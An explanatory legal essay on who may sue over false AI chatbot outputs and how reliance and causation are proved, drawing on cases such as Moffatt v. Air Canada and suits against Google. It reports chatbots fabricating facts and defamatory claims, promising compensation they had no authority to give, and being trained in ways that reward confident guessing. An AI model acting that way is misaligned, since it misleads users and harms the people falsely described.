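# Reliance and causation rules for harms from misleading AI outputs

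## False AI outputs and the parts of a legal claim

In civil law, reliance and causation rules determine when a person who suffers a loss from a false statement can make someone else pay for it. Reliance means acting, or failing to act, because one believed a statement. Causation is the link between the statement and the loss. In June 2025, a man in China asked a chatbot about a university for his sibling's application, and the answer included a campus that did not exist. When he objected, further replies repeated the error and included a promise of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong. He sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan and lost.

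The news site Sixth Tone reported that the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the AI output as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault and that the error did actual harm. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, the court found no harm and held that the software had no authority to make binding promises. The judges also warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, could hold back innovation.

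The sum was small, but the dispute raises questions that every legal system now has to answer about misleading outputs, meaning statements from an AI system that are false, or leave a false impression, on a point that matters to a decision. The questions are who may sue over such an output, whether that person must prove that someone believed it and acted on it, and how a court decides whether it caused the loss.

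Older rules do not settle these questions easily because they developed around human speakers. A ticket clerk who misquotes a fare knows what she said and to whom. The developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which offers it to users (one company may be both), usually have not read the disputed output. They have often warned users that some outputs will be wrong, and the user could often have checked.

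Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers and should be liable for a model's too. They accept that AI lawyers and doctors may then be unprofitable. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends the general law of tort and contract against new statutes for new technology, which he thinks entrench incumbents and become outdated. Both positions rely on existing law, since the comparison with human writers also appeals to it, but neither settles which existing rule should govern. Misrepresentation, defamation, consumer protection and product liability all cover false statements, and they require different proof.

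### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model is a program that repeatedly calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next and adds it. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. When a fact appears in thousands of documents, the most likely continuation is usually true. But the address of a minor campus may appear twice, or never. The model has still learned what such addresses look like, so it can produce a district, a road and a number that fit the pattern but match no real place. The false sentence is as fluent as a true one, so its wording gives the reader little warning.

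Later training can make false outputs more likely by rewarding guesses. Suppose a developer gives the model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If the developer instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the model is more likely right than wrong.

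Connecting a model to a search engine reduces false outputs but does not eliminate them. Google's AI summaries draw on web pages, yet Schneier and Sanders cite tests from early 2026 in which about a tenth of the summaries contained mistakes.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced its test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health. The October 2026 version dropped the questions that had become too easy. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm counts the share on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. This guess rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the "hallucination rate", was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the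 Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models guess far less, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October.

| Model and effort setting | Correct answers | Guess rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
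| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the firm's published scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones. Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, so it has fewer questions it cannot get right, but it still guesses on more than half of them.

The questions are hard and test recall, so these numbers are not error rates for everyday use. But leading models released within months of one another differ more than tenfold, which suggests that guessing depends partly on design. Progress has not been steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, on the earlier version of the test. On the newer version, GPT-6 Astra was at 50% and its successor at 59%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed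 some of its published results for GPT-6 Astra after launch, so companies' own figures need some care as evidence.

### The parts of a claim

A claimant, the person who sues, must prove several separate things, and failure on any one usually ends the case. The closest traditional claim for a false answer is negligent misrepresentation, which covers loss caused by relying on a false statement that the speaker made without reasonable care. A variation on the Hangzhou case illustrates its parts. Suppose the family had believed the answer, paid 6,000 yuan for a room near the supposed campus, and been unable to get the money back.

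The claimant must first show that the company owed them a duty of care over what its chatbot told them. This can be fairly easy when a business puts an assistant on its own website. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong promise of a discount. Duty is harder to establish for the developer of a general chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

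Breach is the failure to take that care. The family might show that the developer could have connected the chatbot to official admissions data, or trained it to abstain when unsure. A low guess rate in a competing model such as Gemini 4 Carbon is some evidence that a more careful design was available, though the developer can answer that Gemini 4 Carbon also gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.2.

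Falsity is seldom disputed when an AI output describes a campus that does not exist. It is harder to establish when each sentence is accurate but the output as a whole misleads. Courts commonly also require that the statement be material, meaning that a reasonable person would have thought it important to the decision. The location of a campus is plainly material to someone renting a room.

To show reliance, the family has to have believed the answer and paid for the room because of it. Courts usually also consider whether trusting a chatbot on this point was reasonable. In the real case, reliance looked weak because the user disputed the answer during the conversation and, as City News Service reported, confronted the chatbot with official admissions documents.

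Factual cause, or but-for causation, requires that the loss would not have happened without the false output. If a family took a room after a false AI answer about it, but would have taken it anyway because an aunt lived next door, the answer did not cause their loss. Reliance and factual cause overlap in this example, but they are separate questions when one person believes the statement and another suffers the loss.

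The proximate cause requirement excludes liability for losses too remote from the wrong. Suppose someone rents a room because of a false AI answer, and a pipe bursts there and ruins their laptop. The answer is a but-for cause of the damage, because without it the laptop would have been elsewhere. But the burst pipe is unrelated to what made the answer false, so most courts would not hold the developer liable for the laptop, though they would still consider the rent.

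The last element is damage, which is 6,000 yuan in this example. The real claimant showed no comparable loss. He sought 9,999 yuan largely because the chatbot had promised compensation, and the court did not treat that promise as the company's.

### Three patterns of harm

The campus case involves direct harm, meaning the person misled is also the person harmed. All the parts of the claim therefore concern the same person, and most of the argument is about whether it was reasonable for them to believe the AI.

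In third-party harm, one person is misled and another is hurt. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. Powless (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that MacIsaac said an AI summary had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender on the national registry. He dropped the suit in July. MacIsaac did not believe the summary, but anyone who did might have avoided him without telling him why. If claimants had to show that they relied on the false statement themselves, every case of this kind would fail. Defamation law therefore looks at how a statement affects a person's reputation among others.

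Scattered harm occurs when a falsehood misleads many people and each loses a little. If a phone company's assistant understates a monthly fee by $3 to 400,000 customers, together they lose $1.2 million a month, but each loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If they sue as a group, the company can insist on asking each of them whether they read the answer, believed it and chose the plan because of it. The cost of 400,000 such inquiries would be many times the damages. AI adds a further complication, because the assistant may have worded its answer differently for each customer and given some of them the correct fee.

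Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous AI summaries a second, by multiplying a 10% error rate by more than five trillion searches a year. This is too high because it assumes every search displays a summary, but if only one in ten did, the result would still be about 1,600 a second. They concede that most of these errors do no damage, so part of the legal difficulty is identifying the few that do.

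### Physical injury and pure economic loss

The type of loss matters as much as who was misled. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property, such as the family's wasted rent. Hospital bills are not pure economic loss because they follow from bodily injury. A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI also concerns bodily injury. He alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

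Courts in common-law countries generally allow negligence claims for physical injury but restrict them for pure economic loss, mainly because they worry about how far such losses can spread. A falling crate injures the people beneath it, whereas a false statement can be repeated and cause financial losses to people the speaker never heard of, in amounts nobody could have estimated or insured. Economic losses are also often transfers. In the campus example, the landlord keeps the rent that the family wasted, so society as a whole loses less than the family does. And people who do business with one another can divide the risk of error by contract beforehand, while a pedestrian hit by a crate has no such opportunity.

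These reasons apply unevenly to AI. An answer in a private chat goes to one known user, so the worry about an unlimited number of claimants is weaker than it is for a published report. That worry is stronger for a false summary at the top of a search page, which many people may see. The contract argument is also weaker when the user accepted standard terms with a click. Courts still have reasons to treat injury and financial loss differently, but a court that did so in every chatbot case without asking how many people saw the output would be extending the rule to cases where its main reason doesn't hold.

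### Section 230

In the United States, a defendant may try to end the case before a court reaches these questions by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. A company whose model composes a sentence that appears on no website looks like one of its creators, so it is doubtful that Section 230 covers a model's own words. Schneier and Sanders make this argument about Google's summaries, which rewrite other people's words, whereas traditional search passes them on. Defendants can reply that a model only recombines what others wrote. That reply has some force when a summary closely follows a page that contains the falsehood, but very little when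 no source contains it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in a case against Meta that Section 230, usually called an immunity, is a defence to liability and not a protection from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticises the ruling. A company that loses the Section 230 argument early therefore cannot appeal at once, and may have to fight the whole case before an appeals court considers it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that this makes it harder for services of any size to get out of lawsuits early. For AI companies, it makes an already uncertain defence less valuable.

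### The order of the choices

If a suit survives that threshold, or the country has no such statute, a court or legislature naturally starts by deciding who may sue, and therefore whether harm to third parties counts. It next decides whether the claimant must prove reliance, and if so, how far a disclaimer or the user's failure to check weakens the claim. Where reliance is too expensive to prove, as it nearly always is for scattered harm, the law can presume it until the defendant disproves it, as securities law does for some investors, or drop the requirement. A claimant with a physical injury can also sue under product liability, but must connect the injury to a defect in the system. Under any of these rules, a claimant who wants compensation still has to show what would have happened without the false output, and the only direct evidence of that may be a chat log and the claimant's own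 word.

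## Deciding who may sue

One false answer can hurt several people in different ways. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which gas heater to buy for her apartment. The answer wrongly states that Firm A's heater is safe to run without a vent and that a safety agency recalled Firm B's heaters last year. She buys Firm A's heater for $400 and has to throw it away. She also forwards the answer to a cousin, who wastes another $400. Firm B loses customers because of the invented recall. Firm C, which makes safe heaters that the answer never mentions, loses a sale it would otherwise have made. The woman's upstairs neighbour breathes carbon monoxide from the heater and spends a week in hospital.

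All five suffered a loss from the same short AI answer. The woman and her cousin believed it, the two firms lost money because other people believed it, and the neighbour may never have heard of it. Courts decide which of them can sue by applying different rules to different kinds of loss, and they developed most of those rules in disputes over audits, advertisements and job references.

### Financial loss and the fear of unlimited liability

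The classic case on financial loss is Ultramares v. Touche, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., was worth about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent, and someone had added about $700,000 of invented sales to its books. The accountants supplied 32 signed copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders but not which ones. Relying on one copy, Ultramares lent Stern money, lost it when Stern collapsed, and sued the accountants.

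A jury awarded Ultramares, a lender, about $187,000 for negligence, but the court rejected that claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that careless auditors would face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A lender could still sue auditors for fraud, and gross carelessness could be evidence of it. To sue for carelessness alone, a lender needed a relationship with the auditors that was close to a contract.

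A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, but each has accepted the developer's terms and may pay a monthly fee, so the woman with the heater could meet even Cardozo's test, while her cousin could not. The developer's total liability might still be large. Suppose 500 million people each ask ten questions a week, and one answer in a million causes a loss, averaging $2,000. That makes 5,000 losses and $10 million a week, or $520 million a year. But an insurer could estimate that figure from past claims, which nobody could have done for Stern's balance sheet.

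An estimate of losses based on past claims is unreliable when many errors occur together, as when a model gives a million people the same wrong tax deadline in the same week.

Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US common law published by the American Law Institute, draws a somewhat wider boundary. It makes a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions liable for the financial loss of those who justifiably rely on it. The claimant must belong to the "limited group" that the supplier intends to guide or knows the recipient will pass the information to. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind, or one much like it. The supplier does not need to know the claimants' names, so if an importer tells its accountants that it will show the balance sheet to a few rubber-trade lenders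 to get a loan, any of those lenders can sue.

It is unclear when a chatbot's developer "knows" who will receive an answer. A user may type that she is preparing a memo for three investors who are deciding whether to buy a warehouse, but no employee of the developer reads this. If only a human being's knowledge counts, a developer that automates everything never knows who will receive its answers, and escapes liability that an accountant would face. If the contents of the conversation count as the company's knowledge, the investors fall within the limited group who may sue. Counting the conversation seems the better reading, because the developer chose to have software receive the information in place of an employee. It would not help other people who relied on the answer unless the user had mentioned them.

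The words "business transactions" are another obstacle. They fit buying a warehouse more easily than buying a heater for one's own apartment or renting a student room near campus. A court that read the section literally would give investors who use chatbots more protection than families who use them.

### Physical harm, including harm to bystanders

Many more people may sue when the harm is physical. Under section 311 of the same Restatement, a person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm that follows when the recipient reasonably acts on it. An injured recipient can sue, and so can any other injured person whom the speaker should expect that action to endanger. The plaintiff need not belong to a limited group, and no business transaction is required.

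In Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District (1997), California's Supreme Court let a student sue over job references she had never seen. School districts that had employed an administrator wrote him glowing references without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old student there accused him of molesting her. The court let her sue the districts that wrote the references because her own school had relied on them. By the same reasoning, the upstairs neighbour could sue over the heater answer. Her claim would still depend on whether the person who acted on the answer did so reasonably, as section 311 requires.

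Section 311 is more workable at the scale of a general chatbot than it first appears, because a heater that gives off poisonous gas injures only the people near it. Systems can also recognise questions about gas, medicines or wild plants fairly easily, so a developer can spend more on accuracy there than on film trivia. However, the developer may respond to liability by refusing all health questions, including those the system would have answered correctly.

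Courts have sometimes declined to impose a duty even when the injuries were severe. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that a reference book had described as safe. The Ninth Circuit rejected their suit against the publisher, which had not written the book, and found that it had no duty to check the contents. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* recounts that the judges feared the threat of liability would inhibit people who wish to share ideas.

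### Bambauer's question about duty

Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, begins with whether the defendant owed a duty of care, the question on which the mushroom eaters lost. *Negligent AI Speech*, the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' summary of her 2023 essay, uses a mushroom example with ChatGPT in place of the book. In the essay's introduction, published on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy under the title *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Bambauer points out that people have always given bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale. Three decades of disputes about the internet have produced tort and free-speech principles for dealing with it. In her account, AI means that a few wealthy companies will now produce much of the careless speech, which makes them attractive to sue.

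Bambauer takes likely cases and asks which existing relationship each one resembles. The comparison matters because the traditional principles are restrictive. A man who repeats a false rumour about mushrooms at a party usually owes no duty to listeners who eat some, whereas a pharmacist who answers a customer's question about a prescription owes that customer a duty of care. An injured user probably has no negligence claim if the chatbot resembles the reference book in Winter, but can easily establish duty if it resembles the pharmacist. The same chatbot can resemble both within an hour, as when a user asks how aspirin works and then how much to give a feverish child of a certain weight. Applied consistently, Bambauer's approach would probably require courts to decide duty separately for each conversation, so developers would not know in advance whether they owed a duty.

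One reply is that a developer is more like the book's author than its publisher. Putnam printed other people's text and had no particular reason to doubt it. A developer's own system composes the answer, and the developer has usually measured how often such answers are wrong.

Another reply concerns free speech, the Ninth Circuit's main reason for protecting the publisher. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. On this view, AI systems have no constitutional rights, and developers build them to produce almost any idea, including ideas that no developer or user has ever held, so nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating anything. If that is right, a court has much less reason to extend Winter to chatbots. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that the First Amendment will probably protect AI output through the users, who have their own rights to speak and to listen,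 although this protection is not absolute. Salib seems to underestimate the users' claim, because a reader's interest in receiving information does not obviously depend on who or what wrote it. But the interest in receiving false dosage instructions is weak, so even a court that accepted the Lawfare view could impose a duty in cases of physical danger.

Judges have so far avoided a general answer. In 2025 a federal judge in Orlando let most of the claims proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager who had become obsessed with a chatbot and killed himself. The judge declined "at this stage" to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Bambauer called the opinion important in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*.

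Some scholars would avoid the duty question. Nina Brown, whose essay a review in the law journal Jotwell pairs with Bambauer's, treats defamation by chatbots as a product liability issue. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) examine a duty that would rest directly on providers. They are concerned with "careless speech", meaning plausible answers with small errors, which they expect to gradually degrade science, education and shared knowledge. Such harm has no obvious individual claimant, so a regulator or consumer association would probably have to enforce the duty.

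### Claimants who lost because someone else believed

Firms B and C, the two heater makers, were never misled themselves. The US Supreme Court has explained in two decisions when such a claimant can sue.

Bridge v. Phoenix Bond & Indemnity Co. (2008) arose from auctions of tax liens in Cook County, Illinois. A tax lien gives its buyer the right to collect a property owner's unpaid taxes plus a penalty, and bidders competed by accepting lower penalties. So many bid zero that the county shared the liens among them in rotation and let each firm enter only one bidder. Phoenix Bond alleged that a rival broke this rule by entering related firms and filing false statements that they were independent.

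If five honest bidders split 100 liens equally, each gets 20. If one of them adds three related firms to the list, the liens are split eight ways and each name gets 12.5. That bidder then collects 50 liens, and each of the four honest bidders loses 7.5.

The county, not Phoenix Bond, had relied on the false statements. Phoenix Bond sued under RICO, a federal racketeering statute that lets people injured by a pattern of crimes, including mail fraud, claim triple damages. The Court unanimously let the claim go ahead. It accepted that somebody probably has to rely on a falsehood before it can do damage, but held that this person need not be the claimant. It also noted that the honest bidders' losses followed directly from the deception, and that no more immediate victim was better placed to sue.

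RICO will seldom apply to chatbots, because mail fraud requires an intent to deceive and most false outputs are accidents, but the reasoning in RICO cases is still useful. Firm B can point to customers who chose another heater because they read about a recall. Firm C has a weaker argument, since the woman might otherwise have bought Firm B's heater, an electric one or none. The heater market has nothing like the county's rotation, under which every lien the cheat gained was one that somebody else lost.

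Lexmark v. Static Control (2014) set out the limits on who may sue as two tests. Lexmark sold discounted printer cartridges to customers who agreed to return the empties, and it put a chip in those cartridges to stop other businesses from refilling them. Static Control, which made a substitute chip for the refilling businesses, sued Lexmark for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute. It alleged that Lexmark had falsely told those businesses that using the substitute was illegal.

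Under the zone-of-interests test, a court asks whether the claimant has an interest that the statute protects. For false advertising, this means a commercial interest in reputation or sales. Under the proximate-cause test, the loss must flow directly from the deception, which normally means that deceived customers withheld their business from the claimant. Static Control did not compete with Lexmark in selling cartridges, but it satisfied both tests. Lexmark had allegedly disparaged Static Control's product by name, and almost every lost sale of a refilled cartridge meant that Static Control lost the sale of a chip.

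Under these tests, a consumer who wastes money because of a false advertisement cannot sue under the Lanham Act, while a business that saw through the advertisement can. The Act also covers only commercial advertising or promotion. If Firm A put an assistant on its own website and the assistant invented the recall, Firm B would have a good argument that this was promotion. A general chatbot's answer is harder to classify as promotion unless somebody paid for the recommendation.

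### People and firms that the output is about

Defamation law gives Firm B a more direct claim because it protects the subject of a false and damaging statement. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that many users will treat a chatbot's output as the last step of an inquiry even if they know chatbots make mistakes, especially when little is at stake for them. For example, a homeowner choosing between contractors has little reason to investigate a rumour about one of them, although the rumour may ruin that contractor.

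Volokh compares the developer to a manufacturer accused of a defective design. The claimant would have to name a reasonable precaution the company omitted. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he gives the example of checking that any quotation in an answer exists in the training data. A specific precaution gives a court something definite to examine, unlike a general complaint that the model should have been more accurate.

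Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the strongest evidence so far that readers acted on a false output. According to its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), employees found in September 2024 that Google's AI summaries described a lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. Google's summary cited four sources, including an announcement by the attorney general that listed ten other parties but did not mention Wolf River.

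The complaint lists unusually specific losses, all from March 2025. One customer cancelled a $39,680 contract after he "Googled" the company and saw lawsuits, and another person turned down a $26,400 proposal. A third customer cancelled a $150,000 system even after the chief executive told him the claim was false. A non-profit organisation withdrew from projects worth $174,044, citing lawsuits by the attorney general's office. The four losses total about $390,000. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reported that, according to the company's chief executive, competitors repeated the false claim to potential customers. Google told the press that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one, but PPC Land found that a search in November 2025 still produced the claim.

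Wolf River wants far more than $390,000. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The contracts listed in the complaint are less than half a per cent of even the lower total. The rest of the claim must depend largely on people who stayed away without explaining why.

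Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of tangible losses. A private claimant generally has to prove only negligence, but under Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), one who proves only negligence on a matter of public concern can recover only for actual injury. Wolf River would then need to show that particular customers left because of the summaries, so what readers thought would be central to the damages.

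A falsely accused business should not have to show that its customers were convinced by the accusation. A homeowner who can buy the same $150,000 system from another contractor at the same price loses nothing by switching, so even a 5% suspicion of fraud is reason enough to switch. The customer who left after the chief executive's assurance may have been in this position. A rule that required full belief would miss much of the harm to the business.

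In October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million over 22 AI outputs from August to October that year. According to the outputs, women had accused him of sexual assault, he had a criminal record, and he had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that the outputs are true. Starbuck says he had complained publicly about earlier false answers since 2023 and sent notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs.

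Starbuck's evidence about readers is thin. He says that his children and colleagues received the outputs, and that two people he does not name approached him. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had been at the riot. He also says that 2,843,917 users received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and then trust it for this number. Google is probably right, because a chatbot does not normally have a record of other people's conversations, and the number may well be another invention.

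On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At that stage, a Delaware judge asks only whether the allegations could possibly be true. Adams also held that a claimant in Delaware does not have to prove that any reader believed the statement. The precedent she cited requires only that a reader "would understand" it as defamatory, which is slightly different, since a reader can understand that an accusation of assault is damaging and still think it absurd. A Georgia judge took a stricter view of belief in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025).

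Starbuck's harder task is to prove fault. The parties agree for now that he is a public figure, so he must show "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular people at Google responsible for the outputs had this knowledge or recklessness. Adams accepted that the legal notices might eventually help prove it. The dispute over damages also does not depend on whether readers believed the statements. Google argued for Tennessee law, under which courts do not presume damage to reputation, but Adams found that Starbuck's emotional distress would be enough under that law too. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that the judge left the novel questions about AI for later.

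In another suit, in Illinois, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, alleges that Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reported that a federal judge let part of his case proceed in September. In October he filed a new complaint, alleging that false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them.

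### What speaks for each boundary

Under the narrowest rule, only people who have a contract with the developer, or something close to one, may sue. Its main advantage is that the developer knows who they are and can adjust its price or limit its promises. The cousin loses little under this rule, because she could have asked the chatbot herself and become a user. The rule makes much less sense for Firm B and the neighbour, who had no chance to agree to anything.

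The case for the limited group in section 552 rests partly on experience with auditors. In 1983 New Jersey's Supreme Court extended accountants' liability to every reasonably foreseeable reader of an audit, but the state's legislature narrowed it in 1995. California's Supreme Court rejected the wider rule in 1992, partly because lenders and investors can make their own inquiries and spread their risks. That reasoning applies well to an investor who receives a chatbot's analysis secondhand but poorly to a tenant or a patient, so a legislature that copied section 552 for AI would do well to drop the restriction to business transactions.

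The best argument for letting bystanders sue over physical harm is that they have no other protection. A bystander cannot check an answer she has not seen, and one false answer can usually injure only a few people. Her position is hard to distinguish from that of a pedestrian hit by a badly made car, whom courts have long allowed to sue.

On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh describes an argument that negligent-design claims should cover injury to people and property but not to reputation, because that harm is less serious. He also concedes that negligence liability may be so unpredictable that developers would restrict their models too much. But the subject of a false output is often the only person with a reason to sue. Wolf River's former customers, for example, may have bought equally good solar panels elsewhere and lost nothing. If the company could not sue, there would probably be no claim,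 however many people had read the summary.

A compromise would make the developer liable to the subject only for outputs that continue after a complaint. Google would then have had to act on Starbuck's and Keene's notices, if their accounts are right, but would not have been liable for errors it had no way of knowing about. A Munich court recently held Google responsible for summaries that, according to ASIS International (2026), it had not corrected after two publishers sent a warning letter. But under this compromise the first victims would get nothing. Most of Wolf River's claimed $24.7 million loss for 2024 may have occurred before anyone at the company had seen the summary and could complain about it.

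The case for excluding Firm C is stronger. Every recommendation, true or false, takes some sales from unnamed competitors, and a court would have to guess which of them would have won the customer. If they could all sue, a case about one wrong answer would require the court to examine the whole heater market. Unnamed competitors should be able to sue only in markets like the Chicago auctions, where the rules make it possible to calculate exactly what each one lost.

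## Requiring proof that the user relied

The woman who bought the heater has a simpler claim than her cousin, the two firms or the neighbour, because she asked the question and spent the money herself. Unless the company lied, she must ordinarily still prove every part of negligent misrepresentation, from duty to damage, including that the company made the statement or that someone or something made it on the company's behalf.

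To prove justifiable reliance, a user must show that they believed the chatbot's output, that they had sensible grounds for believing it, and that they acted on it. Each element needs different evidence. The main evidence of belief is the testimony of the user, who stands to gain financially from the claim. Whether the belief was sensible depends on circumstances such as how the company presented the chatbot. The user's actions are usually documented, for example by a receipt.

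### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about the airline's lower fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered, in a passage quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew out on 12 November, applied for the reduction on 17 November and flew home the next day. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the dispute to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

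Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has since rejected a medical practice's similar argument that its website's chatbot was a third party.

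In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an exchange on a lawyers' mailing list, Hoyle (2024) reached the same result through agency law. He argued that an airline that puts a chatbot on its customer website gives it apparent authority to answer customers' questions, as it would an employee on a live text chat. Under apparent authority, a company is responsible for what is said by those it leads outsiders to think are speaking for it. Holding the airline responsible for everything on its website would cover any output, however odd, whereas apparent authority covers only the sort of statement a customer would expect the chatbot to be able to make, such as a refund procedure but not an offer of free flights for life.

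Falsity was easy to prove because the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page. The finding that the airline failed to take reasonable care has weaker support. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not examine its development or testing. His main reason was that the airline could not explain why its page on bereavement travel was more trustworthy than its chatbot. That is a good answer to the complaint that Moffatt should have checked, but it has little bearing on whether the airline was careless. The decision, read literally, comes close to making a company liable for any false statement on its website.

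The conversation also took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been repeating an incorrectly written script. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and the step may have been even smaller than that. A wrong script is fairly good evidence of carelessness, and much stronger evidence than one wrong answer from a language model that is usually right.

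Rivers accepted Moffatt's stated belief because Moffatt's behaviour supported it. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, and applied for it six days later, well within the 90-day limit.

The airline's best argument concerned whether that belief was reasonable. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer were a link to the page with the correct rule, so the truth was one click away. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. The presence of the link makes the airline's point stronger than it would be if the correct page had been buried elsewhere, but the answer already contained a deadline and a form to fill in. A reader with complete instructions has little reason to click for more. (How far a failure to check should count against a user in other settings is a separate matter.)

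Moffatt acted by buying the tickets, and said they would not have taken a last-minute trip at full fare. Moffatt claimed $880 in Canadian dollars, arguing that each flight should have cost $380. Rivers accepted $380 as the reduced fare because Air Canada was best placed to prove a different figure and had not tried. But he added to that fare the taxes and airport charges that Moffatt would have paid anyway.

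| | To Toronto | To Vancouver | Correct total | Total the tribunal used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 | $1,630.36 |
| Price at the reduced fare | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 | $979.48 |
| Loss | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 | $650.88 |

The tribunal made two $10 arithmetic errors, one in adding up the ticket prices and one in working out the reduced price to Toronto. Both favoured the airline, so the award of $650.88 was $20 too low. Interest and fees brought the payment to $812.02.

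The award also does not fit the evidence well. Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false answer. If Moffatt would then have stayed at home, the loss was the full price of the tickets minus the value of the trip. Rivers instead awarded the difference between the full and reduced fares, which is right only if Moffatt, given a correct answer, would have applied for the reduced fare before flying. That is quite likely, but Rivers made no finding on it.

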